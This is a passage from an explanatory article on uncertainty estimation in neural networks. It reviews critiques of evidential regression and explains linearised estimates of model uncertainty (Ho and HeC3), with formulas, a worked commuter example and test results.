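Training usually stops long before $\nu$ reaches zero. Meinert and colleagues ran Amini and colleagues' cubic-curve experiment 50 times, using 1,000 points whose noise had a standard deviation of 3. The predicted noise peaked at only about 0.7. The width of the Student-t distribution, $\sqrt{c/\alpha}$, was close to 3, so the network had learned the total spread but divided it wrongly.

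The predicted model uncertainty still grew outside the training range. Meinert and colleagues attribute its apparent success to the speed of training. The penalty's gradient for $\nu$ is proportional to the error, so $\nu$ falls fastest at inputs that the network is slow to fit, which often include those with little data. They conclude that only relative differences in the predicted model uncertainty are meaningful, and propose using $\sqrt{c/\alpha}$ for the noise and $1/\sqrt\nu$ as a relative measure of model uncertainty. Noisy inputs also have large errors, so noise affects $\nu$ when it varies across the data. Dividing the error in the penalty by $\sqrt{c/\alpha}$ reduced this effect in a test.

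*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) shows that, in evidential regression, the gradients vanish for examples in a region of high predicted uncertainty, so the network cannot learn from them. It adds a term to the loss to fix this. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) criticises related methods, but its theory does not cover Amini and colleagues' loss. For that loss, it cites Meinert and colleagues' analysis and says the method's success is probably an artefact of optimisation.

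Chemists have nevertheless found the method useful. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) reports that Soleimany and colleagues used it to choose which molecules to add to a training set and to guide a search for antibiotics. The criticism can still hold, because uncertainties can rank molecules usefully even if they are too large or too small to give accurate intervals.

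### Linearised estimates for noise and rare samples

Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*, calculate model uncertainty after training, without adding an output to the network. They approximate the trained network by a linear model whose features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its weights. They then use formulas from linear regression to estimate how much the prediction would vary if the training data were different.

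Let $\Phi$ be the matrix with one row of features for each training example, $F=\Phi^T\Phi$ and $F_\lambda=F+\lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. The two estimates are

$$V_{\text{Ho}}(x)=\hat\sigma^2\,\phi(x)^TF_\lambda^{-1}FF_\lambda^{-1}\phi(x)$$

$$V_{\text{HeC3}}(x)=\phi(x)^TF_\lambda^{-1}\Phi^T\,\mathrm{diag}\Big(\frac{r_i^2}{(1-h_i)^2}\Big)\,\Phi F_\lambda^{-1}\phi(x)$$

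Ho assumes the same noise everywhere and uses the mean squared training error $\hat\sigma^2$. HeC3 uses each example's own error $r_i$. Dividing by $1-h_i$ turns a training error into the error the model would make if that example were left out of training, which corrects the downward bias of training errors.

Suppose the commuter estimates a separate average journey time for each of three departure hours, without weight decay. The table shows the expected values of both estimates:

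| Departure | Drives | Noise variance | True variance of the average | Ho | HeC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:00 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 8:00 | 100 | 9 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 12:00 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.22 | 0.33 |

Ho is high only at noon, when data are scarce. HeC3 is close to the truth at all three hours, and the ratio of HeC3 to Ho is highest at eight, when the data are noisy. So to reduce the uncertainty, the commuter should record more drives at noon and look for information that explains the scatter at eight, such as roadworks.

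On a simulated curve, HeC3 matched the variation between networks trained on 100 resampled datasets, both when the noise was uneven and when one region had few samples. Ho was too low where the noise was above average. On California Housing, Ho was highest for districts with few similar ones in the training data, while HeC3 was relatively high in dense areas with very unequal house values. Nodet and George mapped these results but did not measure coverage.

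Their tests on deep networks used image classification. They gave one group of images random labels and removed another group from the training data, then measured how well each estimate identified these groups among test images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ratio of HeC3 to Ho scored 0.97 for the randomly labeled group on handwritten digits and 0.99 on pictures of clothing. Ho identified the removed group less well, scoring 0.80 and 0.69, and the results varied considerably between runs.

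A separate test measured how well each method identified wrong predictions on photographs. An ensemble of ten networks scored 0.88 with one architecture and 0.80 with another, compared with 0.86 and 0.75 for HeC3. HeC3's estimates took minutes to compute, while training the ensemble could take hours.

The formulas suggest why missing groups are harder to find. Both estimate how much a prediction would vary between training sets, so they leave out any error that would be the same for every training set. With $\lambda=1$, Ho multiplies $\hat\sigma^2$ by 0.16 for an hour with four recorded drives and by 0.25 for an hour with one. For an hour with none, the factor is zero, because weight decay gives the same prediction whatever the other data are. An image from a missing group usually shares some features with the training images, so its estimate is rarely zero, but it can be far too low.
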